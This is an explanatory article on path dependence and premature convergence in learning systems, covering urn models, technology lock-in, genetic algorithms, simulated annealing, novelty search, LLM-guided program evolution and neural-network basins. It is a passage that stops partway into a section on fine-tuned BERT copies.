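# Path dependence and premature convergence in learning systems

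## What do path dependence and premature convergence mean?

Path dependence and premature convergence are two ways the early part of a search can affect where it ends. Both can occur in any system that improves step by step, such as a population of candidate designs under selection, a neural network in training, or a program that learns a game from its own wins and losses. Economists developed most of the theory of path dependence. In *Path dependence*, Puffert gives the example of the standard railway gauge. George Stephenson took the width of 4 feet 8½ inches from old coal tramways near Newcastle, and more than half of the world's railway routes still use it, although engineers have usually favoured a broader one. The term "premature convergence" comes from work on genetic algorithms, which are programs that breed new candidate solutions from the better old ones.

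### Searching step by step

A learning system needs an objective, a number that measures how good a solution is. For a neural network this is usually a loss, which measures error, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is a reward, and higher is better. The optimiser is the procedure that changes the solution to improve this number. Most neural networks learn by some form of gradient descent. The optimiser calculates whether raising or lowering each of the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) would reduce the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats. Each step normally uses a small random batch of the data, so the order of the examples affects the path the weights take.

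Even a network with a single weight $w$ can get stuck at a poor solution. Suppose its loss is $L(w) = w^4 - 2w^2 + 0.5w$. This curve has a deep valley with its floor near $w = -1.06$, where the loss is about −1.51, and a shallow one with its floor near $w = 0.93$, where the loss is about −0.52. A ridge at roughly $w = 0.13$ separates them. Gradient descent with small steps from $w = 0$ ends in the deep valley. From $w = 0.2$ it ends in the shallow one and stays there, because every small move away from the floor raises the loss. The shallow floor is a local optimum, a solution better than all its near neighbours but not the best overall. The starting points to the right of the ridge form its basin of attraction, the set of starts from which the optimiser ends at the same solution (or the same connected group of solutions). Real networks have millions or billions of weights, and how far the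 picture of valleys and ridges applies to them is an empirical question.

Reinforcement learning adds a complication because the learner partly produces its own data. An agent picks actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is its rule for picking actions. The policy is usually a probability distribution over actions, and for a language model each action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. An agent that always takes the action with the best record so far may never find out that it underrated another one. It therefore needs exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them.

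### Why the two terms differ

Path dependence means that the final result depends on the order of earlier steps and on chance events, such as a network's random starting weights or a lucky reward early on, as well as on the objective and the data. In debates about the inductive bias of neural networks (a training method's preference among solutions that fit the data equally well), the term often refers more narrowly to whether separate runs end in the same kind of model. Premature convergence means that a search stops improving at a solution worse than one it could have reached with the same resources.

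Path dependence and premature convergence can each occur without the other. If the loss above were $(w^2 - 1)^2$, the two valleys would be equally deep. The start would still determine whether the run ends at −1 or at +1, but both results would be equally good. The opposite case can occur in a search for the highest point on a landscape with one broad hill of height 1 and a spike of height 10 so narrow that only one start in a thousand lies on its flanks. Nearly every run climbs the broad hill and stops there, so the start rarely changes the result, but nearly all the runs have converged too early.

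Repeating a run with different random seeds and looking at the spread of results will reveal path dependence. Detecting premature convergence requires some independent idea of how good a result was attainable, because a hundred runs can all reach the same poor answer.

A difference between runs partway through is also weak evidence that history affects their long-run pattern. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) distinguishes processes in which history affects individual outcomes from those in which it affects the long-run pattern. One example is elections in early Stuart England, where men took turns in office. Who held a seat in a given period depended on who had held it before, but over time each eligible man held it about equally often.

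### Pólya's urn

The simplest model in which chance events reinforce themselves starts with an urn containing one red and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. Each red draw makes red more likely next time, though the rules favour neither colour.

Any particular sequence of $n$ draws containing $k$ reds has probability $k!\,(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, whatever the order. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so the probability of getting exactly $k$ reds is $1/(n+1)$ for every $k$. After ten draws, for example, no reds, five reds and ten reds are equally likely. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the general result that, starting from $a$ red and $b$ blue balls, the share of red converges with probability one to a random limit that follows a beta distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$. With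 one ball of each colour, this is the uniform distribution, so every final share from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

The same theorem shows how much the final share can still vary partway through, because the next draw depends only on what the urn now holds. After 10 draws with 8 red, the urn holds 9 red and 3 blue balls, and the expected final share is 0.75 with a standard deviation of about 0.12. After 100 draws with 75 red, the expected share is still about 0.75, but the standard deviation has fallen to about 0.04, so the share has nearly settled at a value determined by chance.

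Early draws count most. A red first draw raises the expected final share of red from 0.50 to 0.67, while a red 101st draw raises it by less than 0.01. The order of the draws does not matter, however. Page points out that the urn's future depends only on how many balls of each colour have been drawn, so he calls it "phat-dependent" rather than path-dependent in the strict sense. The urn is path-dependent under the broader definition, which counts accidents as well as order.

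A small change to the rules removes the effect in theory. Suppose each draw adds 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other. Pemantle reports that the share of red still goes to one half with probability one. But the expected gap from one half shrinks only in proportion to about $n^{-0.002}$, where $n$ is the number of draws. The gap closes by less than 3 percent between the thousandth draw and the billionth, and to halve it, the number of draws must grow by a factor of about $10^{150}$.

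### Lock-in to the worse option

Neither colour in the urn is better than the other. The economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied a similar process in which the options have payoffs. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose between technologies A and B. Half lean towards A and half towards B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces, when nobody has adopted either technology, a buyer who leans towards A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who leans towards B gets the reverse. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its payoff.

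While the two technologies have similar numbers of adopters, each buyer follows their own taste, and A's lead over B goes up or down by one like a tally of coin tosses. Once either technology leads by more than 20, even buyers who prefer the other one do better by joining the majority, so everyone makes the same choice from then on. The process has entered an absorbing state, which it cannot leave under its own rules. This random walk reaches one of its two barriers with probability one, after roughly 400 adoptions on average. A chance lead of ten adoptions gives a technology about a 75% chance of taking the whole market.

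Lock-in depends on returns continuing to rise with adoption. An earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), treats adoption as a search in which buyers explore the options through their choices. If a technology's value stays constant or falls as more people adopt it, the market ends up split evenly between the two technologies, whatever order the buyers arrive in. If the value rises and then levels off, both technologies may survive.

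So far neither winner is the wrong one. Arthur's second example makes all buyers alike and lets B improve faster:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 31 |

The first buyer chooses A because it is worth 10 and B is worth 4. That makes A slightly better, so the second buyer chooses it too, and no one ever adopts B, although after 90 adoptions B would be worth 31, compared with 19 for A after the same number. Since the buyers are identical, their order doesn't matter and the outcome is the same every time, so this premature convergence involves no historical accident.

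In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis replied that history can matter without anyone making a correctable mistake. It may determine which of several equally good outcomes occurs, as a childhood whim may settle where a person parts their hair for life. It may also lead to an outcome that people regret but could not have known to avoid. A loss is remediable only if a better course was known and feasible and people did not take it. They argued that Arthur's table produces such a loss only under restrictive conditions. Somebody must know that B is better and pass up the profit from acting on it, while the buyers know only their own next payoff. An owner of B who knew the table could sell below cost at first and recover the money later.

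We can estimate from the table what that would take. Before anyone has adopted A, the owner must win over 21 buyers and compensate them with about 63 units in total for the payoffs they give up. After 100 people have adopted A, the owner must win over 54 buyers with about 435 units. The correction is still possible after this delay, but it takes about seven times as much compensation.

Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case was the video recorder. In the popular account, the superior Beta format lost to VHS because VHS gained an accidental lead. They found that Beta had the early lead, with the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, and that VHS overtook it within months of launching because its larger cassette allowed longer recordings. This is decent evidence that a head start need not lock in a technology, though one case is not enough to establish how often it does.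 Puffert replies that the cases economists cite typically involve poor foresight, so lock-in can be both real and impossible to remedy.

Learning systems look more like Arthur's buyers than the well-informed owner. A basic optimiser takes the step that looks best from its current position, and no part of it stands to gain from an untried option. The people who run it can act as the owner would, provided they suspect that something better exists.

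### Four degrees of irreversibility

Calling a system "stuck" or "locked in" doesn't specify how hard it would be to get it out, so four cases need separate names.

| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | An absorbing state: the process cannot leave it by its own rules | A lead of more than 20 in Arthur's first model |
| Possible but extremely slow | A metastable state: the process will leave in the end, but only after a very long time | Gradient descent with a little random noise in the shallow valley, waiting for a rare run of noise to carry it over the ridge |
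| Possible but beyond the budget | The process would recover in a foreseeable time, at a cost nobody can or will pay | A run that needs 50,000 more steps when the money covers 10,000 |
| Reversible only with outside help | Left alone, the process does not recover, but someone can change its state, data or rules so that it does | A subsidy that moves enough buyers to B |

The boundaries are less firm than a table makes them look. An escape can only be called impossible under stated rules. Buyers who act alone never leave A, for example, but a large enough subsidy moves them. The same state can therefore be absorbing for the process and reversible for someone outside it. Whether an escape is beyond the budget depends on the size of the budget and the price of computing.

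An experiment can separate most of these cases. The experimenter saves a checkpoint (the weights and often the optimiser's state) where the run seems stuck, then continues training one copy unchanged and another with exactly one change, such as more noise or different data. They also train a fresh run from the beginning for the same total number of steps. If the unchanged copy recovers, the run needed more time, and the number of steps it took shows whether it would have recovered within its training budget. If only the altered copy recovers, the run needed outside help to recover in that time, and the alteration shows what kind.

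The fresh run tests whether history caused the poor result. If it ends up just as badly, the more likely cause is the objective, the data or the method, and a different early course might have made no difference. Random variation between runs can produce any of these patterns, so each arm needs several repetitions.

The experiment cannot show whether escape is impossible or only extremely slow. Over a billion draws, the urn that gains 1,000 balls of the drawn colour and one of the other would behave almost the same as an urn that gains only the 1,000. Yet the first is moving towards an even split, while the second will stay close to whatever mix chance produced. A claim that escape is impossible has to rest on the update rule itself, for instance on a proof that an agent can never again choose an action once that action's probability has reached exactly zero.

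## Why do search algorithms settle too early, and what prevents it?

Search algorithms tend to settle early because the steps that make progress also reduce the variety needed for later progress. Genetic algorithms are a good example because their rules are simple enough that researchers can prove which losses of variety are permanent.

### How a genetic algorithm loses variety

Suppose a haulier wants to choose which of 100 parcels to load onto a lorry with a weight limit. A genetic algorithm represents each possible load as a string of 100 bits, where a 1 means that the parcel goes on. It then works as follows:

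1. Generate a population of, say, 100 random strings.
2. Give each string a fitness score, here the value of the load minus a penalty if it is too heavy.
3. Choose parents. In a binary tournament, the program draws two strings at random and copies the fitter one into a pool of parents. It repeats this until the pool holds 100.
4. Cross the parents over in pairs, by cutting both at the same random position and swapping the tails.
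5. Mutate the resulting children by flipping each bit with a small probability, such as 1%.
6. Replace the old population with the children and go back to step 2.

Tournaments spread the best string very quickly. Leave out crossover and mutation for the moment, and suppose one string in a population of $N$ is fitter than all the rest. A tournament copies one of the others only if both draws miss the best string. If the others make up a share $Q$ of the population, this happens with probability $Q^2$, so on average their share falls from $Q$ to $Q^2$ in one generation, to $Q^4$ in two, and so on. The best string's share after $t$ generations is therefore

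$$P_t = 1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)^{2^t}.$$

With $N = 100$, the best string's share starts at 1%, reaches 47% after six generations and passes 99% in the ninth. The formula describes the average course. In a real run, there is about a 13% chance that none of the first 100 tournaments draws the best string, and it is then lost immediately.

Takeover time is the number of generations the best string needs to fill the population. In *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, Goldberg and Deb estimate it as $(\ln N + \ln\ln N)/\ln s$ for a population of $N$ strings and tournaments of $s$ strings. With binary tournaments, the best string would therefore fill a population of 10,000 in 16 or 17 generations, less than twice the time it needs to fill a population of 100. After takeover, crossover can't produce new strings, because swapping the tails of two identical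 strings changes nothing.

Variety also shrinks when there are no fitness differences and each child copies one of the $N$ parents at random. Two children have the same parent with probability $1/N$, which makes them identical. Otherwise they differ as often as two members of the previous generation did. So the chance that two strings differ at a given position is multiplied on average by $1 - 1/N$ each generation. With $N = 100$, it halves about every 69 generations. Biologists call this genetic drift, and Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study it as noise in the selection method.

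Pólya's urn keeps growing, so each draw matters less and the shares settle somewhere between 0% and 100%. Drift has a harsher outcome because the population's size is fixed, so the share of 1s at a neutral position wanders until it reaches 0% or 100%. If the share starts at 50%, the two values are equally likely to disappear. A larger population slows drift considerably but barely slows selection. Going from 100 to 200 strings doubles the half-life of neutral variety but delays takeover by about one generation.

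Selection and chance can also combine to fix the wrong value at positions that do matter. Goldberg and Deb point out that a bit that contributes little to fitness may become fixed early through bad luck, or because it happened to be in a string that was excellent for other reasons. If the best load in the first generation leaves out a small but valuable parcel, the omission spreads along with the load's good choices. Crossover can put the parcel back only while another string in the population still includes it.

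### Why mutation turns impossible into slow

Leung, Gao and Xu (1997), in *Degree of population diversity*, proved that when the mutation rate is zero, the diversity of the population goes to zero with probability one. In the algorithm above, once every string has a 0 at some position, neither selection nor crossover can make a 1 there, so that value is lost permanently. Every generation also has some chance, usually tiny, that a single string wins all the tournaments. Because that chance never falls below a fixed minimum, this is certain to happen eventually, given unlimited generations.

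A uniform population is thus an absorbing state, but its convergence is not necessarily premature, since it might consist of 100 copies of the best possible load.

Mutation removes the absorbing state. If every bit can flip, any string can turn into any other in a single step, so an algorithm that runs forever will eventually find the best string, though the wait may be enormous. Goldberg and Deb note that mutation restores small lost combinations of bits in reasonable time, but that the wait grows exponentially with the number of bits involved.

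With a mutation rate of 1% and 100 children per generation, a particular lost bit reappears after about one generation. Three particular bits flip together in the same child about once in 10,000 generations, and five about once in 100 million. The longer waits matter when the intermediate versions score worse than the current population, because selection removes them before they can build up. For instance, adding a heavy, valuable parcel may improve the score only if several others are removed at the same time.

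Raising the mutation rate to 5% cuts the wait for the right five-bit change to about 32,000 generations. But only about 1 child in 170 would inherit its parent's string intact, compared with more than 1 in 3 at a rate of 1%, and the child with the five right changes would usually have several wrong ones too. Mutation therefore makes escape possible, but when the gap is wide, the population still tends to stay where it is for a long time.

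### Simulated annealing and the price of a guarantee

Simulated annealing works with one current solution instead of a population, and it escapes from local optima by sometimes accepting a worse solution. At each step the program tries a small random change and always accepts an improvement. It accepts a change that makes the solution worse by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ is a number called the temperature. At $T = 1$ it accepts a change with $\Delta = 1$ about 37% of the time, and one with $\Delta = 10$ about once in 22,000 tries. The program lowers the temperature as it runs, so the solution moves freely at first and settles later. At a temperature of zero it would never accept a worse solution, and every local optimum surrounded by worse solutions would be an absorbing state.

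Hajek (1988), in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, determined exactly how slowly the temperature has to fall. The depth of a trap is the smallest climb in cost needed to get from its floor to a lower point. Let $d^*$ be the depth of the deepest trap that isn't a global optimum. If the temperature at step $t$ is $c/\log(1+t)$, the probability that the current solution is a global optimum tends to one if and only if $c \ge d^*$.

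The National Academies' *Probability and Algorithms* (1992) explains the result by counting attempts to escape. Each attempt to leave the deepest trap succeeds with probability roughly $e^{-d^*/T}$, which becomes $t^{-d^*/c}$ under the cooling schedule for large $t$. If $c \ge d^*$, these probabilities add up to infinity, and there will always be another successful attempt. If $c$ is smaller, their sum is finite, and the successes eventually stop.

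If $d^* = 10$ and $c = 5$, the chance of escape at step $t$ is about $1/t^2$, and the chances from the hundredth step onwards add up to only about 0.01. A run still in the trap at that point has about a 1% chance of ever getting out. Such a trap is neither clearly absorbing nor clearly metastable. The run could leave at any step, but because the temperature keeps falling, waiting longer doesn't make escape certain.

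The guarantee can require an impractical number of steps. For a trap of depth 10, the fastest safe schedule is $T = 10/\log t$. Cooling to a temperature of 1 takes only about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, steps. Cooling to 0.5 takes about $e^{20}$, nearly 500 million. Cooling to 0.25 takes about $e^{40}$, which at a billion steps per second is more than seven years. The low temperatures matter because at equilibrium a solution that is worse than the best by 1 is still 37% as likely as the best when $T = 1$, compared with 14% at 0.5 and 2% at 0.25.

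In practice, people generally cool much faster. Multiplying the temperature by 0.999 at each step halves it in about 700 steps. This gives up the guarantee of finding the best solution but produces some solution within the budget, and people often make several runs. The theorem is still useful for judging how long a guaranteed search would take, because the time needed to reach a given temperature while keeping the guarantee grows exponentially with the depth of the worst trap.

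### When improvement leads away from the goal

Mutation and temperature can carry a search across a moderate gap, but some objectives lead it the wrong way over a much longer distance. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Their everyday example is a woven finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart doesn't free them; they must first be pushed together, which looks like a step backwards.

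Lehman and Stanley tested an alternative in simulated mazes. A small neural network steered a robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The NEAT algorithm evolved the networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding units and connections. In one set of runs, the fitness score measured how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. The hard maze had dead ends near the goal, while the route to the goal passed through places with much lower scores.

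In another set of runs the score had nothing to do with the goal. It measured novelty, the average distance between the place $x$ where a robot finished and the $k$ nearest places $\mu_i$ where other robots had finished:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i).$$

The method compared each robot's finishing point with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been novel in their time. Robots scored well for finishing somewhere new and badly for finishing in a familiar dead end. A third set of runs scored robots at random. Each method had 40 runs per maze and up to 250,000 evaluations per run.

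| Score used for selection | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than random selection. Even in the medium maze, this approach needed about 56,000 evaluations on average to reach the goal, while rewarding novelty needed about 18,000. The failures in the hard maze show premature convergence with little path dependence, since 37 of 40 runs ended with the same poor result despite different random starts.

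The result is more impressive because NEAT already protects variety by limiting competition between networks with different structures, which gives new designs time to develop. The fitness-based runs failed despite this protection, presumably because networks with different structures still reached the same dead ends.

Much of novelty search's success, however, came from how the experimenters defined novelty. The goal was a position, and they measured novelty by position, inside a maze that limited where robots could finish. When they opened two outer walls so that robots could wander into empty space, novelty search solved the hard maze in 5 of 100 runs and fitness-based search in 2 of 100, which isn't a significant difference. When they described each robot just by its distance from the goal, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs, because that description treats widely separated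 places as the same if they are equally far from the goal. Novelty search also beat fitness-based search at making a simulated two-legged robot walk, so its advantage isn't confined to mazes. But the advantage seems to depend on someone knowing which differences in behaviour are worth collecting.

### Ways to keep variety, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is weaker selection. If the fitter string wins only 60% of binary tournaments, Goldberg and Deb's approximation gives a takeover time of about 46 generations, instead of nine, in a population of 100. This leaves more time for crossover to combine good parts of different strings, but it also delays the spread of every real improvement by the same factor.

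Other methods change which individuals compete with each other. Fitness sharing divides each individual's fitness by the number of individuals similar to it, which lowers fitness in crowded regions. Suppose 90 individuals search a landscape with a hill of height 10 and, far away, another of height 5. Under sharing they tend towards a split of 60 and 30, because shared fitness is then equal on both hills ($10/60 = 5/30$). The population continues to search both hills, but a third of its effort goes to the lower one.

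Someone also has to choose how similar two individuals must be to count as neighbours, and the program must compare them. Squillero and Tonda (2016), in *Divergence of Character and Premature Convergence*, note that the work of comparing all pairs grows with the square of the population size. For 1,000 individuals, that is about half a million comparisons per generation. They report that diversity in the solutions usually helps more than diversity in the strings that encode them, but is harder to define and compute, so most methods compare the strings.

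Crowding makes each child compete to replace a similar existing individual, often one of its own parents. A good new string then replaces similar strings and leaves the rest of the population unchanged. If the program compares children only with their parents, crowding takes much less computation than fitness sharing and requires no similarity threshold. The drawback is that a very good string can no longer take over the population quickly, even when it is the right answer.

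Island models divide the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few individuals. If a neutral bit is 1 in half of the strings, drift in a single population of 100 eventually removes one of the two values. With ten islands of ten that never exchange individuals, each island loses variety faster, keeping 90% of it per generation instead of 99%. But the chance that all ten islands settle on the same value is only about 0.2%, so the whole population nearly always keeps both.

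Occasional migration then lets crossover combine what different islands have found. The user has to choose the number and size of the islands, and which individuals migrate, how many, and how often. Too much migration turns the islands back into one population, and too little leaves them as small, separate searches. Goldberg and Deb add that multiple populations are not a general solution, because some encodings make it very hard for crossover to cut and splice the right pieces.

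An archive stores a varied collection of past solutions, often the best one found for each kind of behaviour. A solution that scores worse than its current competitors stays available as a starting point for later search. Go-Explore, a reinforcement learning method discussed in a later section, uses an archive of places an agent has reached. Archives can become very large. For example, describing behaviour with six numbers, each divided into ten ranges, gives a million categories to fill.

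Lehman and Stanley found that an archive does not have to be large or precise to be useful. When they kept only 250 entries and overwrote the oldest, novelty search solved the hard maze in all 40 runs. Replacing exact finishing positions with a four-by-four grid raised the average number of evaluations from about 35,000 to 117,000, but the coarser version still worked far better than rewarding closeness to the goal.

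### Evolutionary search with language models

Recent systems use a language model in place of random mutation. The best known is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop in which an automatic evaluator runs and scores each program, the system selects some of the better ones, and a language model writes new versions of them. The search leaves the language model's weights unchanged, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) notes of its own system, which builds on an open-source one inspired by AlphaEvolve. The history of the search is therefore in the stored programs.

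A language model can make sensible changes to a program, whereas random mutations mostly break it. But the model also tends to make the same kinds of changes, which may narrow the search before selection has any effect. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) measured this in *Mutation Without Variation* by removing selection. They asked a model to change a short program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 accepted changes. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language made for the purpose. They ran 150 such chains on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the request and three starting programs.

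A program's skeleton keeps the arrangement of loops and conditions but leaves out details such as whether the agent turns left or right, so comparing skeletons separates real changes from cosmetic ones. In 87% of the chains, the language model produced fewer than 20 different skeletons in 300 steps, so more than 93% of its changes led back to a structure it had already used. The median chain had about 10 skeletons, and some chains ended up switching back and forth between two programs. From the same starting programs, a classical mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one, produced about 143 skeletons per chain.

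In an ordinary genetic algorithm, mutation can restore variants that the population has lost. A language model that gives every possible token some probability could in principle write any program at any step, so a loop between two programs is metastable, meaning the search can eventually leave it, though it may take a long time. But sampling settings often discard unlikely tokens, which may make some programs impossible to reach.

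The narrowing depends on the prompt and the model. In 30 repeated chains per prompt, a request for "exploratory modifications" produced 140 skeletons on average, about as many as classical mutation, while a request for "a small mutation" produced 1.7. In a comparison of seven models, one chain from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced 225 skeletons, while one from Claude Sonnet 4 produced a single skeleton. Each combination of model and prompt had only one run in this comparison, so the ranking of models is tentative.

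The experiment tests only the mutation step, not a complete system such as AlphaEvolve. Selection might push programs out of these loops or narrow the search further. Programs with the same skeleton can also behave quite differently. The small artificial language may have made the problem worse, since models are trained on far more code in ordinary languages. Gurkan and colleagues also cite an analysis of LLaMEA, a complete evolutionary system built on a language model, in which independent runs tended towards structurally similar solutions. If a system's runs all drift towards the same structures, islands that share one model and one prompt will probably add less variety than the same number of islands under random mutation.

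Several systems of this kind already use diverse archives, niching methods (which limit competition between dissimilar solutions) or filters that reject programs too similar to earlier ones. Gurkan and colleagues also suggest running a chain without selection before committing to a prompt, because prompts that look almost equivalent to a human reader can differ greatly in how much variety they produce. A trial like theirs takes only a few hundred model calls.

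## How much does a trained network depend on its starting point and first steps?

Large neural networks rarely get stuck at a high training error. Early researchers had feared they would, because they expected gradient descent to stop in the valley nearest its starting weights, like the run from $w = 0.2$ in the one-weight example, and they expected most valleys to be poor. Large networks have a huge number of low-error solutions, and chance events early in training help determine which one a run finds. Two of these solutions may score the same on ordinary tests but behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

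### Why large networks rarely get stuck at a high error

Gradient descent stops where the loss is flat. With one weight, a flat point is almost always a minimum or a maximum. With many weights, it can also be a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others, as at the top of a mountain pass. A saddle slows training, but a tiny amount of noise is enough to move the weights away from it. For example, $L(x, y) = x^2 - y^2$ has a saddle at $(0, 0)$. With a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $y$ by 1.2, so a displacement of one millionth in $y$ grows to 1 in about 76 steps.

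A flat point is a local minimum only if the loss curves up in every direction. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others, a flat point would have a 1 in 4 chance of being a minimum with two weights, and about a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance with 100 weights. Real curvatures aren't independent, and a larger share of directions curve up as the loss falls, so this argument is rough. But it suggests that most flat points with high loss are saddles and that most minima have low loss.

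Large networks also have more than enough weights to fit their training data. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) cites an earlier finding that several popular image networks can memorise all 50,000 training pictures in the CIFAR-10 dataset even when every label is random. Ordinary training fits the random labels about as quickly as the correct ones.

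The proofs cover much less than this experience might suggest. *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017) analyses simple networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the usual form of gradient descent, which uses random batches.) The paper proves that these networks have bad local minima no matter how many units they have. In the construction, at least half of the training examples leave every unit at zero, and the network classifies the rest correctly with a margin to spare. Neither group produces any gradient, so training stops with a high loss. Because the gradient is zero for each example separately, random batches can't help, and the network is in an absorbing state for plain SGD.

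The same paper gives a case in which SGD very probably ends in a local minimum if the network is small enough and in a global minimum if it is large enough. The larger network still has local minima that are not global, but SGD is unlikely to end in one from a random start.

*SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) proves that SGD reaches a global minimum provided that, roughly, its steps keep pointing at least partly towards the place where training will end. In experiments, real runs had this property for most of training, but nobody can check it for a new network before training it.

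### Perfect training scores, poor solutions

A network can reach zero training error and still be a poor solution. Liu and colleagues showed this by deliberately giving networks a bad start. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out random pixels, gave each copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorised them. Then they trained the same network on the correct labels.

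With plain SGD, a network called ResNet18 went on to fit all the correct CIFAR-10 training labels, as it also did from an ordinary random start. Its accuracy on new images was 56.0%, compared with 84.8% from the random start. The gap depended heavily on the training method:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
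| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With L2 regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With data augmentation and L2 | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Momentum carries some of each step over into the next. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and data augmentation trains on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Most practical training combines some of these methods.

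Plain SGD seems to have made the smallest change to the weights that would fit the new labels. From the bad start, the weights moved a distance equal to about 21% of their final size, compared with 95% from a random start. With all three additions, they moved about 12 times their final size, although L2 inflates this ratio by shrinking the final weights.

In this case, path dependence made the result much worse. More of the same training would probably not have helped, since a network that already fits every label receives very little gradient. Changing the method did help, so the bad start counts as reversible with outside intervention. Liu and colleagues note that a few steps at a very large learning rate might also have worked, but they kept to standard schedules to isolate the effect of regularisation.

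The experiment is best read as evidence that a network's starting point can affect how well it generalises, not that it usually does. Hardly anyone would train a network on random labels by accident, and separate runs from ordinary random starts tended to generalise about equally well on these image tasks.

### When does training settle on a basin?

An ordinary run also has to end up somewhere, and researchers can measure roughly when its destination becomes fixed. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did this by branching a training run:

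1. Train a network for $k$ steps and make two copies.
2. Finish training both copies, each with its own random data order and image distortions. Call the final weights $W_1$ and $W_2$.
3. Test the networks on the straight line between them, whose weights are $\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha)W_2$ for values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

The error barrier is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two ends:

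$$B = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} E\big(\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(E(W_1) + E(W_2)\big).$$

If the barrier is close to zero, the two networks are linearly mode connected, meaning that the straight line between them stays inside a single low-error region. Frankle and his co-authors treated a barrier below 2 percentage points as zero, to allow for noise. They averaged over three initialisations, with three pairs of runs for each.

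When the copies separated at step 0, every network except the smallest had a barrier so high that the networks on the line did no better than random guessing. Sharing the same starting weights was therefore not enough to put two runs in the same region. When the copies separated later, the barrier shrank and then disappeared:

| Network | Task | Share of training after which there was no barrier |
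|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0% |
| VGG-16 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | Large photographs (ImageNet) | 20% |

VGG-16 settled sooner than ResNet-20 despite having about 50 times as many weights, so size alone doesn't explain the order. These figures are based on error on test images. On the training images, ResNet-50 settled later, and Inception-v3 didn't settle at any of the branching points tested.

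The same pattern could arise because copies that separate late have less time to move apart. To check this, Frankle and colleagues gave late copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full new training run, with the learning rate reset to its initial high value. The barriers were indistinguishable from before. So after the first few percent of training, these two networks were in a region they did not leave during another full run with a new data order.

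### Different weights can compute the same function

A barrier between two networks need not mean that they do anything differently. Consider a network with two ReLU units that computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

One network has two hidden units with incoming weights of 1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights to −1 and 1 but leaves the function the same. Halfway between the two networks, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every $x$. The straight line between these two copies of the same solution therefore crosses a large loss barrier.

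The units in a layer of 100 can be ordered in about $10^{158}$ ways, so two runs could easily learn the same things but place them in different units. Some researchers have suggested that networks that appear disconnected would usually be connected if the units of one were first rearranged to match the other. Earlier experiments also found curved paths of low error between networks from different starts. The valleys may therefore be joined, with nothing pushing gradient descent along the route between them.

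*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) mentions a proof that two networks which cannot be linearly connected must work by different mechanisms. The swapped pair above shows that this can hold only if the networks differ in more than the order of their neurons. A barrier is therefore a reason to test separately for a difference in behaviour.

### When equal scores hide different behaviour

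In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, which means they trained the copies further on a specific task. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies began with the same pretrained weights, and the runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT.

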